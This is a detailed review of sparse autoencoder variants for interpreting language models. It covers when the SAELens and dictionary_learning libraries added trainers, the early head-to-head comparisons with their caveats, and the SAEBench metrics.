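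| TopK | June 2024 | OpenAI's repository, June 2024 | 19 November 2024 | By 12 February 2025 | OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 Small, June 2024 |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Pseudo-code in the paper | 3 November 2024 | By 12 February 2025 | Gemma Scope, by 5 August 2024 |
| BatchTopK | Post in mid-2024, paper in December 2024 | Authors' repository | By 8 September 2025 | By 12 February 2025 | Baselines for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2, 2025 |
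| Matryoshka | Posts around the end of 2024, paper in 2025 | Nabeshima's repository | 13 October 2025 | By 12 February 2025 | SAEs with 32,768 latents, 2025 |

### How long the libraries took

SAELens users waited three to four months for a JumpReLU trainer, more than five for a TopK trainer, and about ten for a Matryoshka trainer.

BatchTopK is harder to date because its inventors described it twice. They first wrote a forum post, *BatchTopK*, which probably dates from the middle of 2024 because they mention OpenAI's TopK paper as recent. Bussmann and colleagues then presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024. SAELens had a BatchTopK trainer by 8 September 2025, when Decode Research released a fix that let users set k to a non-integer. The trainer therefore arrived at most nine months after the paper, or about fourteen months after the post.

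Of the variants, gated SAEs have the least certain date for library support. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the design in an April 2024 preprint, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAELens release notes up to about version 3.1.0, from 29 May 2024, do not mention gated SAEs. According to Safety's records, the notes for version 4.0.7, from 23 October, list tests of "JumpReLU/Gated" SAEs. Those tests don't prove that users could train gated SAEs by then, because they also cover JumpReLU SAEs, which SAELens could then load but not train.

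SAELens' developers kept working throughout these delays. They released 40 versions between adding OpenAI's TopK SAEs on 31 July 2024 and adding JumpReLU training on 3 November. They were adding loaders, fixing bugs and reorganising code, which left less time for new training methods.

The TopK trainer arrived 16 days after the one for JumpReLU, which needs a hand-written gradient, even though TopK is the simpler design and its paper came out first. A plausible reason is that people could already train TopK SAEs with OpenAI's code or EleutherAI's library, so another implementation was less urgent. For JumpReLU, outsiders had only pseudo-code.

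The dictionary_learning dates are the latest possible dates, because the release notes list changes in order without dating each one. The order still shows that the JumpReLU and BatchTopK trainers existed before the first Matryoshka code, since fixes to the JumpReLU trainer and work on BatchTopK thresholds are listed earlier. In the README by Marks and colleagues, the sentence on supported architectures includes only the standard, gated and TopK designs, and the BatchTopK and JumpReLU trainers appear only in the list that follows. This suggests that the gated and TopK trainers came first, although a partly updated README is weak evidence.

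The two libraries differ most clearly in when they added Matryoshka SAEs. dictionary_learning had a trainer within about two months of the first forum posts about them, and SAELens added one eight months later. Five days after that, SAELens' developers released a correction that made their version match the one in dictionary_learning. A researcher who wanted to work with Matryoshka SAEs in the spring of 2025 therefore had good reason to choose dictionary_learning, the smaller library, or to modify SAELens' code.

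### Researchers who did not wait for a library

Several groups trained the new designs before SAELens supported them. In a June 2024 update on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's researchers reported replicating the gated and TopK designs, within about two months of the gated paper and weeks of the TopK one. Another group built on TopK to develop BatchTopK in mid-2024.

Llama Scope, a suite of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, came out in October 2024. Its developers used TopK, but they took the length of each dictionary direction into account when choosing the top k, lowered k gradually during training, and converted the finished SAEs to JumpReLU. They also built their own training system, which spread the work over many GPUs and reduced disk load.

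EleutherAI's library served people who had no such team and didn't want to write all the code themselves. An example command in a GitHub copy of its README trains an SAE on every second layer of Llama 3 8B, without SAELens, using eight GPUs with at most 48 GB of memory each.

The TopK trainer in SAELens can't have caused the early spread of TopK, because it arrived in November 2024, when the design was already five months old and had a successor. The trainer could only have made TopK easier to adopt for people who would otherwise have stayed with the L1 penalty, and that group is hard to count.

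Some users got Matryoshka SAEs trained with a modified copy of SAELens before the library officially supported them. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a post that accompanied a set of trained weights, describes these SAEs. SAELens supplied the data pipeline and the modifications added the Matryoshka method, so other users couldn't yet train this variant without similar changes. Each SAE has 32,768 latents in five nested levels, the narrowest with 128, and was trained on 750 million tokens. Two of the levels were made narrower than the language model's own activation vector so that others could study which features an SAE learns first. According to the post, the settings were largely untuned.

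### Loading came before training

SAELens 3.13.1, released on 31 July 2024, added OpenAI's TopK SAEs for GPT-2 Small to the list of pretrained SAEs that users can fetch by name. Version 3.14.0 added Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs on 5 August. According to the release notes copied by Safety, version 4.1.0 added JumpReLU training 90 days after Gemma Scope was listed, and version 4.4.0 added TopK training 111 days after OpenAI's SAEs were listed.

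Loading a trained JumpReLU SAE is much easier than training one. To run it, the code multiplies by a matrix and compares each result with a stored threshold. The developers mainly had to find the files, rename the weights and attach the SAE to the right place in the language model. Their notes for Gemma Scope mention support for the Gemma 2 language model, better handling of configuration files, and trouble with the SAEs for attention layers. To train the same SAE, they also needed the estimated gradient for the thresholds.

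For three months, SAELens users could analyze JumpReLU SAEs but could not train them with the library. The developers also added a set of "canonical" Gemma Scope SAEs, so users don't have to choose among the many sparsity levels that Google DeepMind trained at each layer.

The same order of events recurred in October 2025, when SAELens added support for Temporal SAEs, a newer design. The notes mention work on loading and inference and a comparison with the original implementation, but no trainer.

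SAEs in the JumpReLU format are also easier to move between libraries. Marks and colleagues describe a converter that loads SAELens SAEs into dictionary_learning, but it works only for JumpReLU SAEs. JumpReLU has become a common storage format for SAEs trained in other ways, so this limit excludes fewer SAEs than it would otherwise. SAELens saves BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in that format, and Llama Scope's developers converted their TopK SAEs to it.

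### Released weights as a rival explanation

Researchers studying a particular model usually start with the SAEs already released for it, so their choice of model also determines the variant. In the autumn of 2024, for example, a researcher studying Gemma 2 could download JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, while one studying GPT-2 Small could download TopK SAEs from OpenAI.

The first public sets used ReLU because few alternatives existed. Marks and colleagues offer 19 SAEs for Pythia-70m, covering the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer. Each has 32,768 latents and was trained on 2 billion tokens. By the end of May 2024, SAELens also listed unofficial SAEs for the first Gemma model, called "bootleg" SAEs. Gemma Scope, a much larger official set for Gemma 2, used JumpReLU.

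Released SAE weights should matter more as models grow. Karvonen could train SAEs on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for about a dollar, so anyone working with a model that size can afford to train their own instead of using the published ones. For a 70-billion-parameter model, just collecting the activations is expensive, so most academic groups will probably use whatever has been published.

The interpretability company Goodfire trains SAEs on large models and started from the old design. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes an SAE trained with a plain ReLU on layer 19 of Llama 3 8B. The researchers knew of the TopK, gated and JumpReLU designs, but gave the high-frequency latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs as a reason to stay with ReLU. Such latents fire on a large share of all inputs, which makes them hard to interpret. Goodfire later released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama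 3.3 70B that build on this work, and called them state of the art.

On 8 October 2025, SAELens' developers added advice on which SAE designs to use, and their guide lists the L1 design as legacy. On 27 October, they added support for Goodfire's SAEs, which use that design. Someone who studies Llama 3.3 70B needs an SAE for that model, whatever its activation function, so released weights can keep an older design in use after the main library's developers have stopped recommending it for training.

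Released weights seem to account for a good part of the use of JumpReLU, but they explain the use of BatchTopK much less well. When Karvonen recommended BatchTopK as a good default in *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*, its best-known SAEs were baselines for testing, and no big laboratory had released a famous suite of them. People who chose BatchTopK mostly did so when they trained their own SAEs, so ease of training seems a better explanation for its use.

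Newer suites continue the first pattern. In September 2025, SAELens added a set of SAEs for Llama and Qwen models under the heading "misaligned persona". In January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) presented DeepMind's successor to Gemma Scope on the blog of Neuronpedia, a website where people browse SAE latents without installing anything. Visitors to the site have even less reason to think about the variant than people who load an SAE in code.

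### Counting users

The easiest number to find is a project's count of GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark it. Bloom and Chanin's SAELens library had 1,220 in February 2026. That indicates a sizeable audience for a specialised tool, but a star applies to the whole library and doesn't show whether the person trained a TopK SAE, loaded Gemma Scope or never installed the package.

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, is more promising. SAELens tags the SAEs that users upload through it, so anyone can list them. The saved format doesn't reliably show the variant, but the repositories also contain a configuration file with the training settings, so someone could work through those files and count the variants each uploader trained. That count would still leave out SAEs made with dictionary_learning, EleutherAI's library or private code, as well as those that researchers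 trained for a paper and never uploaded.

A survey of papers would better show which variants researchers choose to train. It would need to separate the SAEs a paper relies on from those it includes as baselines, because almost every paper on a new variant also trains the old ones.

Without such counts, the best available evidence is the impressions of people close to the work. In *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, one of the people who added Anthropic's training recipe to SAELens wrote that most practitioners don't use JumpReLU SAEs, since BatchTopK SAEs are much easier to train and are also considered state of the art. The writer suspects that training difficulty is the cause because, in their own experience with DeepMind's recipe, a run seemed broken until a billion or more tokens had passed. Karvonen's cheap example run would have ended long before then.

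This is one well-placed person's impression. It can be consistent with the wide availability of Gemma Scope, because many people may have loaded JumpReLU SAEs while few outside the large laboratories trained any. SAELens' guide gives Gemma Scope and Anthropic as the examples of JumpReLU use, and both examples come from organisations with plenty of compute and staff.

*Domain-specific SAEs*, a study of SAEs for specialised text, trained every SAE with the gated design on Gemma 2B but remarked that a new project would use TopK "for convenience". It doesn't specify whether TopK was more convenient because k can be set directly or because the code was better. In *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Han shared a single gated SAE on Neuronpedia, a far smaller release than Gemma Scope.

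The vision-language project *sae for vlm* copied its trainers directly from dictionary_learning. The two sets of trainers match, including the gated, JumpReLU and TopK files, and the name of the project's Matryoshka trainer contains the misspelling "matroyshka", which also recurs in dictionary_learning's release notes. The project's own script for Matryoshka experiments spells the word correctly. Because the project copied every variant at once, the presence of a gated trainer in the folder doesn't show whether anyone ran it.

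### Did the field move quickly to all the new designs?

Three papers introduced gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs between April and July 2024, and the larger laboratories tried them immediately. But new projects' use of the three designs differed considerably, so the dates only partly support the common account that researchers dropped the L1 penalty in 2024 and moved to these designs.

The TopK paper appeared about six weeks after the gated SAE paper. JumpReLU, from much the same DeepMind team, came three months after the gated SAE paper and offered the same per-latent threshold without the extra reconstruction. Both libraries added support for gated SAEs, but the large public suites used other designs. Evidence that many groups made gated SAEs their usual choice is hard to find.

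TopK spread early through OpenAI's code and weights, and researchers soon modified it. SAELens could train it from 19 November 2024, but by October 2025 the library's developers were steering users towards BatchTopK and JumpReLU. If they ever recommended TopK, they did so only briefly. Because BatchTopK is a small change to TopK, this can also be seen as a success for the TopK family, with a better version replacing the original.

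Of the three variants, JumpReLU had the strongest start among people who load SAEs, through Gemma Scope. It seems to have lagged among outsiders who train their own, although SAELens' maintainers think it may be better than BatchTopK.

Developers also keep using older designs after the advice has changed. A 2026 Hugging Face model card, *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, describes a TopK SAE with 40,960 latents and k = 128. Its developer presents it as the first TopK SAE for the main activation stream of a Qwen3.5 model, and lists an earlier SAE from March 2026 that used ReLU on an MLP layer. So in 2026 at least two developers were still training designs that SAELens calls legacy. SAELens and TransformerLens did not support the model, so the developer of the TopK SAE attached it with ordinary Hugging Face code. The advice in SAELens's guide has limited influence on people who train without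 the library.

The label "legacy" reflects what a few maintainers recommend for new training runs. Their recommendation may well be right, but the label is no better than the other impressions as a measure of what researchers were doing in October 2025.

### The same few people

A small group wrote much of this code, and some of them also invented the variants. Adam Karvonen is one of the three developers of dictionary_learning, whose README links to SAEBench under his GitHub account. He also co-wrote the Matryoshka paper with Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and Neel Nanda.

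David Chanin maintains SAELens with Joseph Bloom and also turned dictionary_learning into an installable package, a change listed under his account in the release notes for its first version. Nanda is an author on the papers for four of the six variants (gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), and the activation buffer in dictionary_learning follows an approach from his replication of Anthropic's work.

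This overlap probably explains some of the lags. The first Matryoshka trainer in dictionary_learning came from Karvonen's own branch of the code, so someone who knew the method well wrote it while the work was fresh. Nabeshima had described the idea separately in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which linked to code. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, by Bussmann and others, built on BatchTopK, which the library already had or would soon add. SAELens had no author of the method among its maintainers and took until October 2025 to add a Matryoshka trainer. Neither library had an author of the JumpReLU paper on its team, and users of both relied on other people's reading of the pseudo-code.

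Agreement between dictionary_learning and SAELens is weaker evidence than it appears. Karvonen and SAELens' guide both recommend BatchTopK as a default, but the two projects share contributors, and SAELens' Matryoshka code follows the version in dictionary_learning. If that version contained a mistake, SAELens could have copied it, and matching results from the two libraries would not be independent.

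None of this is evidence of favouritism. Karvonen's recommended default was BatchTopK, which he didn't invent, rather than the Matryoshka design he helped develop. The SAELens post in favour of JumpReLU promotes a recipe from Anthropic and credits it fully. Both libraries include trainers for designs that compete with those of their own contributors. The field is young and few engineers know how to train SAEs, so the same names would turn up in most places anyway. Without their unpaid or lightly funded work, there would be fewer variants to compare.

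## What did the first head-to-head comparisons show?

Researchers who dropped the L1 penalty in 2024 had a handful of comparisons to guide them. Four came from the papers that introduced gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, and each paper tested its own design. The only comparison by outsiders was Anthropic's June 2024 test of gated and TopK SAEs, neither of which it had proposed.

The studies found that the new designs reconstruct activations much better than the L1 design but differ little from one another. They found little sign that the new designs' latents are easier to interpret. Later benchmarks complicate these results. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs behave very differently as L0 changes.

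| Study | New design | Language models and layers | Latents per SAE | Compared with | Latents rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, April 2024 | Gated | One-layer GELU-1L; Pythia-2.8B, five layers; Gemma-7B, four layers | 131,072 on Gemma-7B | ReLU with 50% more latents | 342 |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | TopK | GPT-2 Small, layer 8; GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | 32,768 and 131,072 in the main comparisons | ReLU, gated, ProLU | None |
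| Anthropic, June 2024 | None | An 18-layer model in the one run described in detail | About 256,000 in that run | ReLU, gated and TopK with each other | 100 |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, July 2024 | JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 | About 131,000 | Gated, TopK | 405 |
| Bussmann and colleagues, December 2024 | BatchTopK | GPT-2 Small, layer 8; Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 3,072 to 24,576 on GPT-2; 16,384 on Gemma | TopK, JumpReLU | None |

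ProLU, in the second row, is a threshold design by Glen Taggart that resembles JumpReLU. The last two papers have no L1 baseline because they compare new designs only with other recent ones. No study in the table tested all five designs under the same conditions.

### The gain over the L1 penalty

To test gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of attention blocks, the outputs of MLP blocks, and the residual stream, the running total that each block adds to. At each site they trained several SAEs with different penalty weights and plotted the percentage of loss recovered against L0. They gave the ReLU baseline 50% more latents to match the extra compute that gated SAEs need in training.

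These pairs of SAEs on Gemma-7B, from the conference version of the paper, recover about the same share of the loss:

| Site | ReLU: L0 | ReLU: loss recovered | ReLU: live latents | Gated: L0 | Gated: loss recovered | Gated: live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 27.8 | 97.2% | 88% | 12.3 | 97.1% | 97% |
| MLP output, layer 20 | 56.8 | 87.2% | 97% | 24.4 | 87.8% | over 99% |
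| Attention output, layer 20 | 25.1 | 83.0% | 92% | 10.1 | 84.0% | 90% |
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 25.4 | 97.9% | 39% | 4.3 | 97.8% | 98% |

At layer 20, the gated SAEs need fewer than half as many active latents as the ReLU SAEs, which fits the paper's main claim of about half. On the shrinkage score, where 1 is ideal, the gated SAE in the first row gets 0.997 and the ReLU SAE gets 0.879.

The percentages make it easy to miss how much the SAEs increase the model's loss. In the first row, each SAE raises Gemma-7B's loss from 2.54 to 3.03, while setting the residual stream to zero raises it to 19.6. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two designs, since both are measured on the same scale.

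Rajamanoharan and colleagues write in their main text that gated SAEs won at every site they tested, but in an appendix they mention one exception among the MLP and residual stream sites on Gemma-7B.

Gao and colleagues also found that TopK clearly improved on L1. With 32,768 latents, TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same L0. The gap widened as they added latents at a fixed L0 of 128, so TopK helped most in the large SAEs they wanted to train. Its advantage over earlier methods was larger when they put the reconstructions back into the language model than when they measured reconstruction error. They present these results as curves and give no single number comparable to the gated paper's "half as many latents".

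### Did the L1 design get a fair test?

The apparent best result for gated SAEs, about a sixth of the active latents in the last row of the table above, came against a ReLU SAE with only 39% of its latents alive. That baseline was meant to have 50% more latents than the gated SAE, but it had about 76,000 live ones, compared with 128,000 for the gated SAE. None of the ReLU SAEs that the paper lists for this site had a higher share alive. At the residual stream of layer 27, between 1% and 3% of the baselines' latents were alive, compared with about 30% for the gated SAEs.

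Dead latents made the SAEs much less accurate. Two of the ReLU runs on the residual stream of layer 20 had similar L0, 21.3 and 25.2. In the first, nearly all latents were alive and the SAE recovered 95.7% of the loss, while in the second only 3% were alive and it recovered 90.7%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the death of latents "unpredictable" and say that resampling made it harder to search for good settings. So some of the gated design's advantage on Gemma-7B probably comes from avoiding dead latents, which a better L1 recipe might also have done.

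The researchers tuned the baseline mostly on the smallest model, GELU-1L, where they searched for the best learning rate for ReLU SAEs. For Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, they rescaled the loss and changed the learning rate to match. They saw no noticeable difference in the trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered, and didn't search further.

OpenAI's baselines were stronger. Gao and colleagues tried 20 combinations of learning rate and penalty weight for ReLU, as well as two resampling schedules. They tried 15 combinations for gated SAEs and 18 for ProLU, with two ways of estimating its gradient. Their baselines had few dead latents, usually no more than their TopK SAEs had. TopK still beat ReLU, so dead latents can't explain the whole gain over the L1 penalty. They were less confident in their GPT-4 runs than in their GPT-2 runs, although the results agreed.

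Neither paper's main comparison includes a ReLU SAE with its weak activations pruned after training. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty tends to leave many latents weakly active, and each counts as much towards L0 as a strong one but adds little to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a low penalty and then pruning it sometimes works better than training with a higher penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also thought that pruning might close some of the gap between ReLU SAEs and the newer designs. A pruned ReLU SAE would have been a harder baseline to beat, and adding it would have taken almost no extra work.

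In another experiment in the gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the dictionaries alone by discarding the trained encoders and using an iterative solver to pick the latents for each input. The gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most sparsity levels. The best ReLU dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, did about as well as the best gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20.

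This suggests that the gated SAE's advantage comes largely from its encoder, which is better at choosing a few latents from the dictionary, and less from the dictionary's directions. The advantage is still useful, since people normally run an SAE with its own encoder, but it is weaker evidence that an SAE with lower error has found truer features.

### Anthropic's replication

In February 2024, Anthropic's researchers had tried replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for large activations and so penalizes them less. Error fell at the same L0, but the latents became significantly harder to interpret, and they abandoned it. This gave them reason to distrust a lower error, so they wanted to know whether gated and TopK SAEs, which also reduce shrinkage, had the same problem. Their own lab had published the L1 design, so they had no obvious motive to favour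 its replacements.

The first head-to-head comparisons plotted squared error against L0 for standard, gated and TopK SAEs. The gated and TopK SAEs started with matching encoder and decoder weights. The decoder directions could vary in length in the gated SAEs but not in the TopK SAEs. The gated and TopK SAEs performed about equally well, and both did much better than the standard SAEs.

The new designs had also received less tuning than the standard SAEs, which Anthropic had been refining for longer. The TopK SAEs, for example, had no AuxK loss to revive dead latents. The new designs still outperformed the standard SAEs, whereas in the papers that introduced them, any imbalance in effort probably favoured the new method. This makes the replication better evidence of a real gain over L1 than a repeat by the inventors would have been, although it is a brief post, offered as the kind of preliminary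 results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

They then tested interpretability in a blind trial. The raters saw the texts on which a latent fired most strongly, along with examples from seven lower ranges of activation. They gave each latent two scores from 1 to 5:

- Consistency: 5 meant a clear pattern with no exceptions, and 1 meant no discernible pattern.
- Complexity: 5 meant a rich theme across diverse contexts, such as "feelings of togetherness", and 1 meant a latent that fires on a single token.

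The researchers scored 100 latents without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference between the runs. A sample of 100 across several runs can only detect large differences. They say in a footnote that their error bars are probably too narrow, because a few unintelligible latents can greatly change the consistency score.

The raters didn't see the weakest activations, because Gated and TopK SAEs have visibly different patterns there that would have revealed the design. This made sense for a blind test, but it excluded the range where the designs differ most. The researchers were unsure whether the weakest activations matter for interpretation.

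They also scored 200 to 250 latents from each of four runs with Clerp, an automatic system in which a language model writes an explanation of a latent and the explanation is used to predict where the latent will fire. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A gated SAE and a TopK SAE with k = 20 scored as well as a standard SAE that had a lower L0 and much higher error, so the lower error didn't seem to reduce interpretability. But the researchers point out that an SAE with fewer weak activations may simply be easier to predict.

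They concluded that both designs were strong alternatives with "little downside risk". They were more cautious about whether either had found better directions, since fixing shrinkage can lower the error without changing the directions. They thought SAEs should be judged on whether they help people debug a model, steer it or find its circuits, which none of their tests measured.

### Latents that fire very often

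Anthropic's main worry was about latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Its researchers counted the latents that fire on more than one token in 100 and on more than one in 1,000:

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on more than 1% of tokens | Latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
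| Standard (L1) | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The gated and standard SAEs are the easiest to compare because they have nearly the same L0. The gated one has about 14 times as many latents above 0.1%, but slightly fewer above 1%. TopK has far more above 1%, even at k = 20, where fewer latents are active per token than in the standard SAE. So a higher L0 can't fully explain the difference.

Very frequent latents tend to be hard to interpret, and they also contribute disproportionately to the reconstruction. In a run with k = 100, Anthropic's researchers found dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and they couldn't interpret most of these latents. Some other runs with high k had several latents that fired on 20% to 50% of tokens and had no clear explanation. The researchers then examined the most frequent latents in an SAE with k = 20 and about 256,000 latents, and judged that they weren't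 a problem.

They advised training at a lower L0, which the new designs make practical because those designs have less error at any given L0. They also wondered whether they had been too quick to reject the tanh penalty, which had also produced frequent latents.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the same pattern in July. On Gemma 2 9B, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, and JumpReLU SAEs had no more of them than TopK SAEs. These latents tended to be less interpretable, though they became more interpretable at lower L0. Gated SAEs had about as many latents that fired on over 1% of tokens as JumpReLU SAEs did, and considerably more at higher L0.

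They point out that fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on over 10% of tokens in any of their SAEs. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, that is fewer than 80. Even so few could make up a noticeable share of the activity, since 75 such latents would account for at least 7.5 active latents on an average token, and all of these SAEs had an L0 below 100. A researcher who looks up which latents are active on a sentence would keep running into them.

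Some frequent latents do have a meaning. Gao and colleagues looked at the most frequent latents in their GPT-2 Small SAEs and kept finding the same ones:

- one that fires more and more towards the end of a text, active on about 40% of tokens
- one that fires more towards the beginning, active on about 35%
- one for the first token, active on about 30%
- one for repetitive text such as series of dates, active on about 20%

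Even so, the weaker activations of the last two looked uninterpretable. At k = 512, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's activations, the SAEs had many latents that activated frequently and became noticeably harder to interpret.

Frequent latents may also be part of why the newer designs reconstruct better. In a footnote, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that changing JumpReLU's loss to remove these latents might raise its error towards that of gated SAEs, and that gated SAEs may already be close to the best an SAE can do without them. If so, part of JumpReLU's lead over gated SAEs comes from latents that are hard to interpret.

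### Were the new latents easier to understand?

Two of the papers by the designs' inventors include blind human ratings. For gated SAEs, 5 raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 7 judged 192 from Gemma-7B, half from each design. They answered "no" (scored 0), "maybe" (1) or "yes" (2) to whether each latent was interpretable.

Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with an interval from 0 to 0.26, which is labeled 90% in the text but 95% in a figure caption. A test of whether gated latents were more interpretable gave p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two kinds are similarly interpretable.

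The results behind the average differed by site. On MLP outputs, gated latents scored 0.40 higher, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.63. On attention outputs the difference was 0.05, and on the residual stream gated latents scored 0.07 lower. The researchers looked at sites separately only after the main analysis, so the MLP result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. All the raters were authors or colleagues, and because of a debugging problem, they weren't blind to the site for the attention SAEs on Gemma-7B.

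In the JumpReLU comparison, five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, or 405 latents in total. JumpReLU, gated and TopK latents received similar ratings. With 135 latents per design, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 8 percentage points either way, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of ten points between two designs.

The researchers' choice of SAEs adds some noise, because they took those whose L0 came closest to 20, 75 and 150. Bussmann and colleagues object that the L0 of these SAEs differed significantly. The objection matters for the ratings, because sparser SAEs tend to be easier to interpret. It matters less for the curves of error against L0, which show each SAE at its actual L0.

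Rajamanoharan and colleagues also had Gemini Flash, a Google language model, explain 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and predict their activations. The average correlation was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, but the spread within each design was much larger than the gap between the two averages. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, so a high score doesn't prove that an explanation holds for new text. Latents from a randomly initialized SAE scored much lower but still well above zero.

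In the TopK paper, Gao and colleagues ran two automatic comparisons with the L1 design but no human comparison. In the first, they checked whether single latents matched known categories in 61 classification tasks, such as sentiment. TopK generally did better than ReLU, though they describe this measure as quite noisy.

In the second comparison, a program wrote a pattern for each latent, a short sequence of tokens with gaps, to predict when the latent fires. This method can only test simple latents. The patterns for TopK latents caught over 1.5 times as many of the real activations as those for ReLU latents, with slightly lower precision (over 0.9 times the ReLU level). This is some evidence that TopK latents have fewer stray activations, and almost the only evidence in these papers that a new design is easier to interpret than the old one.

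Bussmann and colleagues did not assess the interpretability of BatchTopK latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar.

### The gap among the new designs

In each of the four papers where inventors tested their own new design, it did better than the best competitor or about as well. Gao and colleagues describe TopK as comparable to gated SAEs in one passage and as the best overall in another. Anthropic found TopK and gated SAEs similar.

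Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs at three layers and three kinds of site in Gemma 2 9B, using 8 billion tokens for each SAE. They measured the rise in the model's loss on 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens. JumpReLU was consistently better than gated SAEs, and as good as TopK or slightly better. They call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods and also argue that it takes less compute to train. They show results only for Gemma 2 9B, though they mention similar early results on the Pythia models.

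The JumpReLU researchers treated the competing designs fairly in most respects. They trained TopK SAEs with the AuxK loss, and gated SAEs with both their original loss, where dead latents reached about 40% at layer 20, and a version that avoided this problem. But all the designs shared one learning rate, and the researchers describe their initial search for good settings only in terms of JumpReLU. That search led them to train without momentum, an optimizer setting that carries over part of earlier updates, because this helped JumpReLU slightly. Gao and colleagues had used a momentum of 0.9 for TopK. TopK trailed by so little that this difference might matter.

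The comparison of BatchTopK with JumpReLU has a similar weakness. Bussmann and colleagues trained all their SAEs on 1 billion tokens. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU at k = 16, 32 and 64, both in reconstruction error and in how much it harmed the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error at all three levels but harmed predictions less than JumpReLU only at k = 16. At k = 32 and 64 on Gemma, the ranking depends on which proxy metric the reader trusts.

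Bussmann and colleagues may also have undertrained their JumpReLU SAEs, using 1 billion tokens when SAELens' maintainers consider 2 billion the minimum for Google DeepMind's recipe. DeepMind used 8 billion, though for much wider SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues copied DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001 but used a learning rate about four times higher. That bandwidth assumes rescaled activations, and they don't say whether they rescaled theirs. Their comparison of BatchTopK with plain TopK is more trustworthy, because the two designs differ almost only in their selection rule. BatchTopK had lower error than TopK at every k on both models, and mostly kept its lead as they varied the number of latents on GPT-2 Small.

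These small differences affected which methods researchers chose. Google DeepMind wrote in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that it used JumpReLU for its public SAEs because it was a "slight" improvement over other approaches and because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. BatchTopK also lets that number vary, but it didn't yet have a paper. Bussmann and colleagues recommended BatchTopK over JumpReLU partly because the user can set L0 directly.

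## How well can shared benchmarks tell one variant from another?

The 2024 papers judged variants mainly by reconstruction error at a given L0. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven variants on eight metrics, including one for reconstruction. The variants were the six described above and p-annealing, a ReLU design with a modified sparsity penalty. They trained over 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia-160M, with each variant at three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and six target L0 values, from 20 to 640.

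All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate, so differences between variants don't come from the data. The trainers came from dictionary_learning, so the results apply to that library's versions of the variants. Training on 500 million tokens may also have hurt JumpReLU, since Google DeepMind's recipe for it seems to need far more.

### What the metrics measure

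Loss recovered works as before. So does automated interpretability, except that the language model predicts only which texts activate a latent, not how strongly. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can edit one fact without changing related ones, such as making the model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The unlearning metric tests whether suppressing some latents removes dangerous biology knowledge without harming other knowledge.

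The other four metrics test how neatly an SAE separates concepts that people have already labelled.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents capture a concept, such as positive sentiment. The code finds the k latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts, averaged over 35 tasks. The main results use k = 1.

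**Absorption** measures how often a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. The test uses first letters. A classifier trained on the language model's activations finds the direction for "starts with S", and sparse probing finds the SAE's main latents for that letter. Suppose the activation for "snake" contains the direction with strength 10, of which the main S latent supplies 2 and a snake latent supplies 6. The absorption score for this token is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. SAEBench reports one minus the average score, so higher is better.

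**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained only on texts about male professors and female nurses, so it uses gender as well as profession. The code sets the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession gets 90%, the SCR score is 15/30 = 0.5.

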